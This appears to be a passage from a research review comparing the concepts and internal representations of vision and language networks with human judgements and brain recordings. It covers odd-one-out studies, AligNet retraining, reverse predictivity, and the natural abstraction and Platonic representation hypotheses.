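They also checked which concepts the networks handle poorly. They kept only the triplets that the human dimensions predict correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and sorted them by the dimension that contributed most to the similarity of the chosen pair. Networks did well on food and animals and poorly on sports equipment and royal objects, especially if they had trained only on ImageNet. A plausible reason is that a crown and a throne look nothing alike and belong together only because of what people do with them. Captions could supply that kind of knowledge,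 and networks trained with captions did much better on sports, but they were among the worst on vehicles before the linear transformation.

For most networks, a linear regression recovered the most important human dimensions with an R² above 0.7, but it did worse on the minor ones. These networks therefore have the main human concepts, in the sense that they carry the same information, and they differ from people more in how heavily they weight those concepts.

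### The same choice for different reasons

Two systems can both pick the starfish as the odd one out for different reasons, one responding to what the animals are and the other to their outlines. To find out how often this happens, Mahner and colleagues treated a network like another participant. They used VGG-16, an older image classifier that neuroscientists have studied extensively, and derived 20 million odd-one-out choices from its responses to 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects. The method that gives 68 dimensions from people's choices gave 70 from the network's.

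Two experts then labelled each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), a mixture or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or a network. Most human dimensions were semantic. The network had far more visual and mixed ones, and so did four other networks. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, favoured visual properties less, but still more than people do. An independent check found the same pattern using a language model's representations of text instead of the experts.

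Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, and the usual tests supported the names. When Mahner and colleagues generated new images to maximise a dimension, the images fitted its label, and changing an object's colour or shape mostly affected the dimensions they expected. Problems appeared only when they compared the network's dimensions with human ones. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.8, but the correlations fell steadily across the remaining pairs. In one pair, both dimensions seemed to mean "animal", but the human dimension was consistently high for animals, while the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. This is an example from an actual network of the problem of stand-ins, such as fur for animals. A researcher who had looked only at the network's top-scoring images would have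 labelled the dimension "animal" and missed the difference.

They also measured how much each dimension influenced a choice by deleting dimensions one at a time and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed. Across 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, even more than expected from their number, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for the network. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions. As with the two box machines, we can't infer from agreement on the task that two systems rely on the same variables.

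The experiment shows which features are strong in the layer just before the output, but not which ones determine the label, so it does not establish that the network has no semantic knowledge. VGG-16 never had the task of judging similarity, and the dot product used in place of similarity ratings leaves every feature at its existing strength.

### Models that can answer for themselves

Researchers can give language models the odd-one-out test directly. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million judgements about the 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which also accept images. From these judgements, the researchers recovered 66 dimensions that people could interpret and that grouped objects much as people do. The dimensions also matched activity in brain areas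 that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models' choices agreed with people's more than the other models' choices did.

Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as similar to human ones in fundamental ways but not identical. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, identify the models as ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are several generations behind current systems. Du and colleagues' study can show that models of that period had already learned much of the structure in human judgements, but not how closely today's best models agree with people.

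A network trained only on text can also predict many of the choices people make when sorting objects. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, LLaMA3-70B, a series of descriptions each followed by the right word, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They took the model's internal state just before it produced the word, and used the similarities between these states to predict choices that people had made about photographs. The predictions were right 63.2% of the time, slightly more often than those from the vision networks in the 2022 study, even after the linear transformation. Predictions from older word representations, which record only which words tend to occur together, were right 48.1% of the time.

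A model that has never processed an image does about as well as the best vision models, so the task must depend much more on what people know about objects than on how the objects look. That fits the finding that people's choices are mostly semantic. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model *sees* as people do.

### More abstract matching

In *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) tested tasks more abstract than sorting foxes from starfish. They compared over 200 networks with macaques, US adults and children, and Tsimane people, who live in the Bolivian Amazon. All of them did match-to-sample tasks, choosing the option that went best with a sample image. One task concerned what objects look like and mean, another concerned how regular a shape is, and the most abstract one concerned relations between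 things.

As the task became more abstract, the networks' decisions diverged further from those of human adults, as did the monkeys'. Yet RSA showed that the networks shared internal structure with every human group. Li and colleagues take this shared structure as a sign of overlapping strategies, and suggest that networks that fail to act like adults may resemble earlier stages of development or evolution.

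The behavioural result is more informative than the RSA result, because coarse categories alone can produce much shared structure in RSA. The comparison with monkeys is suggestive, but networks and monkeys can fail the same relational task for unrelated reasons. To support the idea of a common path towards abstraction, the networks would have to make the same specific errors as monkeys or young children.

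Li and colleagues also report that agreement with people depends on architecture, scale, training method and whether the network learned from language. The 2022 study, however, found that architecture and scale hardly mattered. Both results may be right, because the 2022 study measured the similarity of everyday objects, and a larger network or a different design could help with relations without changing which objects the network represents as alike.

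### A missing hierarchy

People organise objects at several levels. A poodle is a dog, an animal and a living thing. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues argue in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) that networks capture similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but not broader relations, such as those between dogs and fish. In one standard classifier, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits, which have similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

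To test this, they collected a new set of odd-one-out choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Five people judged each triplet of photographs. In coarse triplets, the photographs come from three different categories. In fine triplets, all three come from the same category. In boundary triplets, two share a category and the third comes from another.

Networks did best on boundary triplets, which resemble a classifier's training task, and many did worst on coarse ones. The standard classifier ViT-B agreed with the human majority on 89% of boundary triplets but only 36% of coarse ones, barely better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could be given the question directly, reached 90% on boundary triplets and 61% on each of the other two kinds. So even a network that is excellent at telling categories apart may have almost no human-like structure above the category level.

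### Retraining on human-like judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training a network on the human choices in THINGS almost always made it worse at learning new categories. With only 1,854 images, a large network overfits and loses some of what it had learned before. The researchers therefore used the human choices to adjust one network, then used that network to produce far more training data. Their method, called AligNet, has three steps.

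1. *Make a teacher.* They took SigLIP-So400m, a large network trained on images with captions, left its weights alone and fitted a linear transformation on top. They fitted it to estimates of how likely people were to pick each object, which preserve the difference between an obvious triplet and a close call. A penalty kept the transformation close to a plain rescaling, so that images which had been neighbours mostly stayed neighbours. The teacher's accuracy on THINGS rose from 44% to 62%.
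2. *Generate judgements.* They ran over a million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and grouped them into clusters of similar images. They then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and had the teacher assign probabilities to the three possible pairs.
3. *Train students.* They trained other networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

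The training loss for each triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's *p*:

loss = Σ p log(p / q)

The sum runs over the three pairs. If the teacher has the person's probabilities in the fox example and the student has the network's, the loss is about 1.39. A student that gave each pair one third would have a loss of 0.47, and one that matched the teacher would have a loss of zero. A confidently wrong student therefore has a higher loss than an undecided one, and the student learns the teacher's uncertainty as well as its choices.

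The table gives the percentage of Levels triplets on which each network agreed with the human majority, before and after retraining.

| Network | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| DINOv2, trained on images alone | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
| SigLIP, trained with captions | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| One person compared with the others | 62 | 66 | 89 |

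After retraining, all three networks agreed with the majority on coarse triplets more often than one person agreed with the other four. An individual has quirks that a majority vote removes, and the networks learned from judgements pooled over thousands of people, so their higher agreement doesn't mean their judgements are more human than a person's.

The improvement carried over to tests that played no part in the training. In one set of judgements, where people had arranged pictures by similarity, ViT-B's correlation with people rose from 0.06 to 0.75. The retrained networks were also less certain about the triplets that took people longer to decide. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's decision times had been close to zero for most networks, and it rose to 0.4 or more. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tested similarity within single categories,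 however, retraining helped with animals and cars but made little difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables. They suspect that this is because the human data came from THINGS, which has more animals and vehicles.

Retraining usually made the networks more useful. Given one labelled example of each category, they classified new images better in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, such as poodles instead of Dalmatians. On photographs chosen because they fool networks, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. Gains on blurred or noisy images and on drawings were smaller, and SigLIP got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, gained little or nothing on the robustness tests, so better networks may have less to gain.

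### How much comes from the human judgements?

Copying a large, capable teacher could help the student even without human data. Muttenthaler and colleagues checked this by repeating the procedure with a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices.

For ViT-B, the teacher not fitted to human data raised agreement on coarse triplets from 36% to 56%, nearly two thirds of the full gain. For DINOv2, which began at 57%, the same teacher lowered agreement to 49%, while the fitted teacher raised it to 69%. DINOv2, the stronger network, therefore needed the human data to become more human-like, but ViT-B gained a lot just from copying a better network.

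The practical benefits came mostly from retraining the student to copy a teacher. When networks had to learn a category from one example, this retraining made much more difference than whether the teacher had been fitted to human choices. The fitted teacher did give better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically reliable advantage. Human-like concepts thus make networks somewhat more capable, but by less than the headline gains.

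Another experiment is evidence that the effect on concepts is real. From pairs of images in the same category, the researchers chose the 200 whose similarity differed most between the student of the fitted teacher and the student of the unfitted one. 49 people then rated how similar the two images in each pair were in content. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities in the student of the fitted teacher, and at −0.12 with those in the other student. However, the researchers told people to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured the student that had learned from mostly semantic judgements.

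They also trained a network from scratch on only the teacher's judgements. It came close to the other retrained networks on THINGS, but when it learned ImageNet categories from one example each, its accuracy was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. A network can therefore match people's judgements of which objects are alike and still be much worse than another network at recognising them.

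As with models trained on brain recordings, a retrained network's score on similarity judgements is no evidence of convergence, so other tests matter more. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not compare the retrained networks with brain recordings. They also did not change one concept inside a network to see whether its decisions changed accordingly, so we don't know whether the networks use the new structure as people would. They worked only with images, though they expect language models to have similar gaps.

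They acknowledge other limits. The networks assign one fixed similarity to each pair of objects, but people's judgements depend on context. A whale is like a shark to someone painting the sea and like a cow to someone teaching biology. Judgements also vary between individuals and cultures, and a teacher model fitted to pooled choices erases those differences. Human judgements also contain mistakes and contradictions, so matching them perfectly may not be desirable.

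### Learning to learn new concepts

AligNet makes networks more human-like but doesn't explain why people's concepts have the structure they do, since children don't learn from millions of odd-one-out choices. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (Demircan, Binz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the structure comes from having to learn new tasks quickly. The same apple may matter for its colour, for being food or for some arbitrary role in a game, and a person has to learn which property matters from a few examples.

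To test the idea, the researchers needed thousands of different tasks, which they created by applying a sparse autoencoder to CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a much longer list of values, most of them zero. Many of these values correspond to concepts people can name, such as "small animals" or "fabric items". For each value, the task was to decide whether an image has the corresponding property, and how strongly.

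A second network then received sequences of 120 images. It was given the correct answer after each image and had to infer from these answers which of 7,251 properties each sequence was about. Its image inputs were linear transformations of an existing vision network's features, and training adjusted both the transformation and the second network. Afterwards, the researchers kept only the transformation and compared the transformed features with the originals.

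They did this with four vision networks. In every case, the transformed features predicted people's choices on THINGS better than the originals did, and on Levels they did so in eleven of twelve comparisons. They also better predicted how people learned a hidden rule, such as whether objects belong in a kitchen, and fMRI responses in the areas that respond to faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The fMRI comparisons used scans of only three people. The main statistic for the behavioural tests measures confidence that one set of features fits people better than the other, and that confidence can be very high even if the improvement is small.

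To test whether practising on so many meaningful tasks could explain the benefit by itself, Demircan and colleagues trained a control network on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each, so it never had to work out which task it was doing. The control predicted human behaviour less well in most comparisons and brain activity less well in all the high-level areas. Networks trained instead on tasks based on textures and object parts, or on CLIP's raw activations, also behaved less like people, but they were not consistently worse at predicting brain activity.

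Since the transformation is linear, it could only reweight and recombine features that the vision networks already had. This agrees with the earlier evidence that networks have much of the information people use but weight it differently. It is less clear that the pressure to learn quickly produces humanlike weights without human guidance. The method used no human similarity judgements, but its tasks came from CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote, so the tasks were partly based on properties that people had thought worth mentioning. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks inherit CLIP's biases, and leave open whether tasks from another source, such as acting in a physical environment, would have the same effect.

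## Which features do networks share with brains, and which are their own?

Networks with equal brain scores can match different parts of the brain's activity, so researchers have begun to score a network's features one at a time.

### Features that recur across networks

Chen and Bonner scored more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training task. They obtained the dimensions with principal component analysis, which replaces a layer's overlapping units with uncorrelated dimensions, ordered from most to least variation in the layer's responses. They gave each dimension two scores, based on 872 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen.

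- *Universality* measures how well other networks predict the dimension. For each other network, a regression predicts the dimension from that network's activations, and the researchers correlate the predictions with the actual values on new images. The score is the median of these correlations. If four networks predict a dimension with correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, its universality is 0.8.
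- *Brain similarity* is calculated in the same way, but with a person's fMRI responses as the predictor, averaged over the eight people.

Most dimensions scored close to zero both on how widely networks shared them and on how well they matched the brain. A small group scored high on both, and very few matched the brain while being specific to one network. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets of trained networks. The correlation arises partly because dimensions that vary more tend to score higher on both. After Chen and Bonner corrected for each dimension's rank by variance, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40.

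Untrained networks share dimensions too, because the same photographs pass through similar random filters. But those dimensions reflect simple properties, such as broad gradients of brightness, and match the brain much less well. A dimension shared across networks therefore doesn't necessarily match the brain. Chen and Bonner point out that if researchers trained a set of networks to count red pixels, the networks would all share that count, but it would have little to do with the brain.

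The dimensions that recur across trained networks capture the subject matter of photographs as well as edges and colours. In the layer just before the output, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs into clusters such as people, sports, animals and food. Their dissimilarity matrix correlated at 0.37 with one based on the photographs' captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions. Reducing each network to its five most universal dimensions slightly raised its RSA score with the brain, so a good RSA score may reflect only a handful of dimensions.

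### What the recurring features represent

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of networks and asked people what the recurring dimensions meant. They ran 22,248 photographs through 162 vision models, using 12 photographs for each of the 1,854 objects in THINGS. For each model, they made a table of how similar its responses were to every pair of photographs, then broke the table down into 50 dimensions with no negative weights, much as researchers do with people's odd-one-out choices. They matched each model's dimensions with those of every other model and scored each dimension by how closely it agreed with its matches, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement.

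The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Agreement between two runs of the method on the same model is only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached roughly two thirds of the possible agreement. Online participants then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on a dimension and judged what the photographs had in common.

| | Least universal dimensions | Most universal dimensions |
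|---|---|---|
| People saw no common theme | 78% | 4% |
| Variation between kinds of object, as opposed to photographs of one kind | about 29% | about 78% |

Participants described 80% of the most universal dimensions as conceptual, or as both conceptual and visual, but they saw only the photographs that scored highest on each dimension. In Mahner's earlier study of VGG-16, a dimension that looked like "animal" from its top photographs was low for some animals and high for cages. Some of the universal dimensions could have similar exceptions, and a mistake that most networks make would also count as universal.

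Across 162 models, the universality of a model's dimensions correlated with how well it predicted macaque IT cortex (0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). A group of weak models could produce much of these correlations, since 25 of the networks were trained on narrow tasks and had very low universality. Comparing dimensions within each model avoids this problem. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of people's choices and the less universal half 37%, both better than the 33% expected from guessing. The difference between the halves is reliable but small.

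Mahner and colleagues also tested nine networks that had been retrained on human-like similarity judgements with AligNet. Retraining made eight of them more universal and improved predictions of both IT cortex and behaviour. This is some evidence that AligNet also improves how well networks match the brain, which its developers had not tested. But as in AligNet's own tests, some of the gain may have come from copying a strong teacher model rather than from the human judgements.

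### Predicting the network from the brain

The unshared features are easy to miss with an ordinary encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the network. Suppose a network encodes three unrelated features, *a*, *b* and *c*, with one unit for each, and a brain encodes only *a* and *b*. The model can predict the brain's activity well because the network has both of the brain's features. Reverse predictivity measures how well brain activity predicts the network's units, so it would show that the brain can't predict the unit for *c*.

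| | *a* | *b* | *c* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain predicted from network | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |
| Network predicted from brain | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The network gets a perfect score in the usual direction however many extra features it has. Only the reverse score reveals *c*.

Muzellec and Kar (2025) applied this test to macaque IT cortex in *Reverse Predictivity*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images of ten objects, such as a bear, a chair and a plane, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings or other artistic variations. A conference abstract on the work, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), reports recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys as they distinguished between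 pairs of the objects.

Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT cortex responses often had units that those responses could not predict. This asymmetry appeared in several architectures, including AlexNet, ResNet and a vision transformer. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's IT responses from the other's, they got similar scores in both directions.

They then compared the units that IT cortex predicted best with those it predicted worst. The best-predicted tenth was better at predicting which images people and monkeys would find hard to classify. IT neurons that another monkey's cortex predicted well were also better at predicting human behaviour. So the shared features seem to be the ones most closely tied to recognition in primates.

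Kar concludes in the university's release that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a unit whose responses can't be predicted from cortical activity might have little influence on the network's answers. To find out, researchers would need to silence such units and see whether the answers changed.

### Could too few electrodes explain the asymmetry?

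Researchers can record every unit in a network but only a tiny sample of the neurons in IT cortex. If the brain in the example did encode *c*, but no electrode was near a neuron that responded to it, the scores would still be 100% and 67%. Weighted sums of 288 recording sites can vary in at most 288 independent ways, while a layer may have 100,000 units.

Noise also affects the two directions differently. Suppose 80% of the variance in a neuron's averaged response is signal, and the signal matches unit *a* perfectly. Predicting the neuron from the unit explains 80% of the variance, which becomes 100% after dividing by the noise ceiling of 80%. Predicting the unit from the neuron also explains 80%, but the unit has no noise, so its ceiling is 100%. The score therefore stays at 80% unless researchers correct for noise in the predictor.

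The comparison between monkeys addresses part of this problem. How accurately the two animals' recordings predict each other is more informative than whether they do so equally well, because both recordings are small and noisy, and two equally poor samples would predict each other equally badly. If *c* were common in IT cortex, some of the second monkey's recorded neurons would respond to it, and the first monkey's recordings would fail to predict them. A monkey-to-monkey score well above the reverse score therefore suggests that the network's units really differ from typical IT neurons.

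*Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (Kar, 2025) gives the best available figure for how well one monkey's IT cortex predicts another's. Across eight macaques that had seen 640 images, one monkey's IT cortex explained about 60% of the variance in another's, after an adjustment that estimates what larger samples of neurons would give. A network should therefore be judged against 60%, not 100%. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) used older recordings from 168 sites and found a reverse score of only 12% for a network that had learned without labels. The two figures come from different images and methods, and the asymmetry is especially large in this kind of network, but the gap looks too wide for sampling to be the only cause.

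The control can't rule out features that are weak or rare in IT cortex, because electrodes in both monkeys would tend to miss them, and there may be many. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share dimensions of brain activity far beyond the few strongest ones, across nearly four orders of magnitude. A few hundred electrodes would miss most of these dimensions. So the asymmetry is good evidence that a typical network unit differs from a typical IT neuron, but weak evidence that the brain lacks the features in question.

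Researchers could use *Reverse Predictivity*, the software library Muzellec and Kar released with the study, to repeat the analysis with fewer neurons. If the reverse score is still rising when all the neurons are included, recording with more electrodes would raise it further. Researchers could also match a network to the monkey recordings by keeping only 288 of its units and adding realistic noise, then see whether the asymmetry disappears.

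### What raises the reverse score

Adversarial training makes a network's units easier to predict from brain activity, as Mineault (2026) notes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* when discussing Muzellec and Kar's results. One interpretation is that ordinary networks learn brittle features, which help with the training photographs but can be destroyed by a tiny change to the image. Adversarial training discourages networks from relying on such features, so fewer units would represent something the brain doesn't.

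The abstract of Muzellec's talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports that larger networks, and networks optimised harder for a single task, predicted the brain better but were harder to predict from it. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks could improve prediction in both directions. If the result for larger networks holds generally, scaling up a network adds features of its own faster than it adds shared ones, and a standard benchmark would show only the improvement in predicting the brain.

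A higher reverse score doesn't always mean that a network has gained brain-like features. Real units usually mix several features. If every unit is an equal mix of *a*, *b* and *c*, and the brain shares only *a* and *b*, the brain explains two thirds of the variance in each unit. If training then shrinks the variance of *c* to a quarter of that of *a* or *b*, the brain explains 2/2.25, or 89%, even though the network still has the same three features.

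Kostousov and colleagues tested something close to this. In many networks, the variance of the *i*th strongest dimension is roughly proportional to i^(−α). With α at 1, the tenth dimension has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α at 1.5 it has about a thirtieth. The researchers added a penalty during training that pushed α towards a chosen value. In the networks where variance declined most steeply, the reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. Sampling can't explain that change, since the brain recordings came from the same electrodes throughout.

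The networks also became worse at predicting the brain. The harmonic mean of the two scores rose from about 20% to 31%, which implies that the forward score ended at only about 33%. The penalty itself seems to have done some harm, because networks that ended up with nearly the same α as the original had lower reverse scores. The experiment shows that the asymmetry depends partly on how a network distributes its variance, but it tested only one layer of one type of network, so it doesn't show how much of the asymmetry in other networks has this cause.

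### A shared core and a long tail

Chen and Bonner's results suggest that networks and brains share their most important dimensions, while Muzellec and Kar's suggest that much of a network has no counterpart in the brain. Mineault argues that both can be true because networks and brains share a small core of strong features, while each network also has many weak features of its own. Methods such as RSA barely detect the weak features.

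A researcher could honestly report very different figures for the overlap between a network and a brain, depending on the measure. Suppose a network has 5 shared features with a variance of 20 each and 95 features of its own with a variance of 1 each. Its CKA with a brain that has only the 5 shared features is √(2000/2095), or about 0.98. The shared features account for 100/195 of the network's total variance, so if every unit mixes all the features in proportion to their strength, the brain explains about 51% of each unit's variance. By a simple count, 5% of the network's features are shared.

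The account fits most of the evidence, but it doesn't predict one finding by Mahner and colleagues. They removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's similarity table. Universal dimensions mattered no more than model-specific ones (a correlation of 0.01 across all dimensions). If the shared features were always the strong ones, removing them should have made the reproduction worse than removing the others did.

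The method may account for part of this. It keeps only 50 dimensions per model, which leaves out most weak features, and its similarity formula compresses large distances. Still, the result suggests that some features specific to one network are strong. Chen and Bonner similarly found, on a smaller scale, that some of a layer's ten strongest dimensions had low universality. It seems safest to conclude that shared features are usually strong, but that strength alone doesn't show a feature is shared.

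It is also unclear whether a feature found in only one network must be absent from the brain. CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, held a session on this question because comparing networks to find the best model has little point if every good network converges on the same brain-like features. Chen and Bonner found very few dimensions that matched the brain but not other networks. However, their brain data came from fMRI, which blurs together the activity of many neurons and could hide weaker matches.

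### Choosing the map by comparing animals

All of these scores depend on the type of map researchers allow. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that network units selective for one category don't behave like the human brain regions selective for that category. Yet weighted sums of a network's units predict the responses of those regions, and the category-selective units are neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. Whether the network shares the brain's selectivity therefore depends on whether researchers compare single units or weighted sums.

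One way to settle this, described earlier, is to use only the maps needed to predict one animal's responses from another's. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, call these maps the inter-animal transform class. This approach calls for testing in both directions, because any animal's responses should be predictable from those of any other in the population. A network whose responses could pass for an animal's would therefore have to predict the animals' responses and be predictable from them.

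To learn what such maps look like, they trained copies of one network from different random starting weights and treated each copy as a separate animal. Linear regression predicted one copy's activations from another's only moderately well. The copies were close to linearly related just before each layer's nonlinearity φ, but φ then distorted each copy's responses differently. Undoing φ, fitting a linear map and reapplying φ gave much better predictions. A second network flexible enough to learn almost any map did no better at matching the same layer.

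Two networks that had learned nearly the same thing looked only moderately alike under a linear map, so a unit with a low reverse score may still encode something the brain represents. A linear map could miss even more in the reverse direction, where the regression has to approximate any nonlinear relationship from a few hundred neurons instead of many thousands of units.

In mice, a similar correction improved prediction from one animal to another. In human fMRI, ridge regression did best, and the correction made no clear difference, perhaps because voxels are too coarse. Matching single units, which is stricter than regression, gave worse predictions. It was also worse at telling brain areas apart, since it often failed to match the same area across two animals.

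Predicting networks from brain responses was also better at separating models. Thobani and colleagues compared versions of a network that differed in how strongly training encouraged nearby units to respond alike, as nearby neurons do in cortex. Predicting human fMRI responses from the networks barely distinguished these versions, but predicting the networks from fMRI clearly favoured those trained with moderate encouragement. Earlier studies had also singled out these versions for the layout of their units. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that recording only some of the neurons may distort results in this direction, a problem they have not yet solved.

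### Do brains and networks change in the same way?

Another approach is to compare how two systems respond to a change. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) tests whether a change such as "more animate" has corresponding effects on a brain and a network. The method has four steps.

1. Choose a property, such as animacy, and find the direction that corresponds to it in a third system, such as CLIP's representation of captions.
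2. For a pair of photographs, measure how far apart they are in that direction, and use fitted linear maps to predict how the brain's and the network's responses should differ as a result.
3. Translate the predicted brain change into network activations with another linear map, and measure how far it is from the predicted network change. Do the same from network to brain.
4. Divide the average mismatch by the mismatch obtained after shuffling the pairs.

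A score of 0 means the two systems change in perfect correspondence, and a score of 1 means they correspond no better than chance. If the average mismatch is 1.2 and shuffling raises it to 3, the score is 1.2/3, or 0.4.

In a simulation, an artificial brain encoded an object's horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and colour. One model encoded only the two positions, and another encoded only the other three properties. A standard measure, the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the brain's responses and any weighted sum of the model's, was about 0.99 for both models. Other measures gave the models different scores but didn't show which properties each one lacked. The new score did, at about 0.02 for the properties a model encoded and about 0.57 for those it didn't.

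Kamitani then applied the method to fMRI data from five people and to three vision networks, using 50 test photographs. Of the six main properties, animacy had the best score at 0.39, where lower is better, and the next best was 0.52. Changes in meaning matched most closely between late visual areas and deep layers, while changes in properties such as brightness matched most closely between early visual areas and shallow layers. The networks therefore shared some kinds of change with the brain much more than others, which a single score would not have shown.

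These "changes" are differences between photographs of separate objects, because nobody made a single object more animate while holding everything else constant. A dog differs from a car in having fur as well as in being animate, so a brain that responds to animals and a network that responds only to fur could still score well.

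## Does the overlap come from the world or from shared training conditions?

Networks and brains seem to share a core of strong features. This may be because the world has a structure that any good learner ends up representing, or because networks learned from photographs that people took, using labels and captions that people wrote. Both explanations fit the results for today's vision networks. An overlap that comes from the world should persist in systems that learn from unfamiliar data or become far more capable than their overseers, whereas one that comes from shared training conditions may shrink.

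### The natural abstraction hypothesis in three parts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
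- *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

In a sealed box of gas, any small uncertainty about the molecules grows as they collide, until an observer can predict only what stays constant: the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. A gear likewise contains a vast number of atoms, but only the gear's angle affects the rest of the gearbox. If "gear" and "tree" are summaries of this kind, learning them would help any system predict the world.

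Brain comparisons can't test abstractability, because it is a claim about physics whose truth doesn't depend on whether brains exist. Wentworth proposes testing it by running detailed simulations and measuring how much information about one part of a system reaches distant parts. Odd-one-out choices help test human-compatibility because they reveal which dimensions people use. But a full test would also have to compare those dimensions with a list of the world's summaries, computed without human help.

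Comparing networks with brains tests convergence, but the learners vary less than the hypothesis requires. A typical image classifier is built very differently from a brain, but it learns from English category names. Monkey IT cortex groups objects much as human IT does without such names, but monkeys share most of our evolutionary history and have similar eyes.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

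*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related claim that AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the objects we perceive are shadows of ideal forms. In the paper's analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same event.

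The theoretical argument is about which events tend to occur together. For events *a* and *b*, one can measure this with

log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

which is zero if the events are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than chance. According to Ramidi and Scharp, Huh and colleagues assume that each kind of data records the underlying events without losing anything. The quantity would then be the same for images and text, so a learner could recover the same similarities from either. Actual captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so the assumption holds only in part. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models have similar structure but call the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. In their view, the statistical structure of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it.

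The main evidence comes from 1,024 images on Wikipedia and their captions. For each image, a vision model picks the *k* other images it represents as most similar, usually ten. A language model does the same with the captions. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

score = average over *i* of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Here A(i) is the vision model's list for item *i* and B(i) is the language model's. If three of the ten entries match, the item contributes 0.3. Random lists would score about 0.01. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, so the two lists shared an average of 1.35 entries. Huh and colleagues relied less on the size of such scores than on the trend that more capable language models agreed better with vision models.

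### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. One reason is width, the number of features in a layer. Even unrelated systems have a centred kernel alignment (CKA) above zero. If each has *d* uncorrelated features of equal variance, their expected CKA on *n* images is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 images, that is 0.2 for systems with 256 features and 0.8 for systems with 4,096. The other reason is depth, since researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

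To correct for both, the EPFL group shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, then found the highest score again. After many shuffles, they took the value τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded and treated it as the new zero:

corrected score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Any score below τ counts as zero. With a τ of 0.80, for example, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25.

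They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's capability (a correlation of 0.86). Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. In further tests, they found that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

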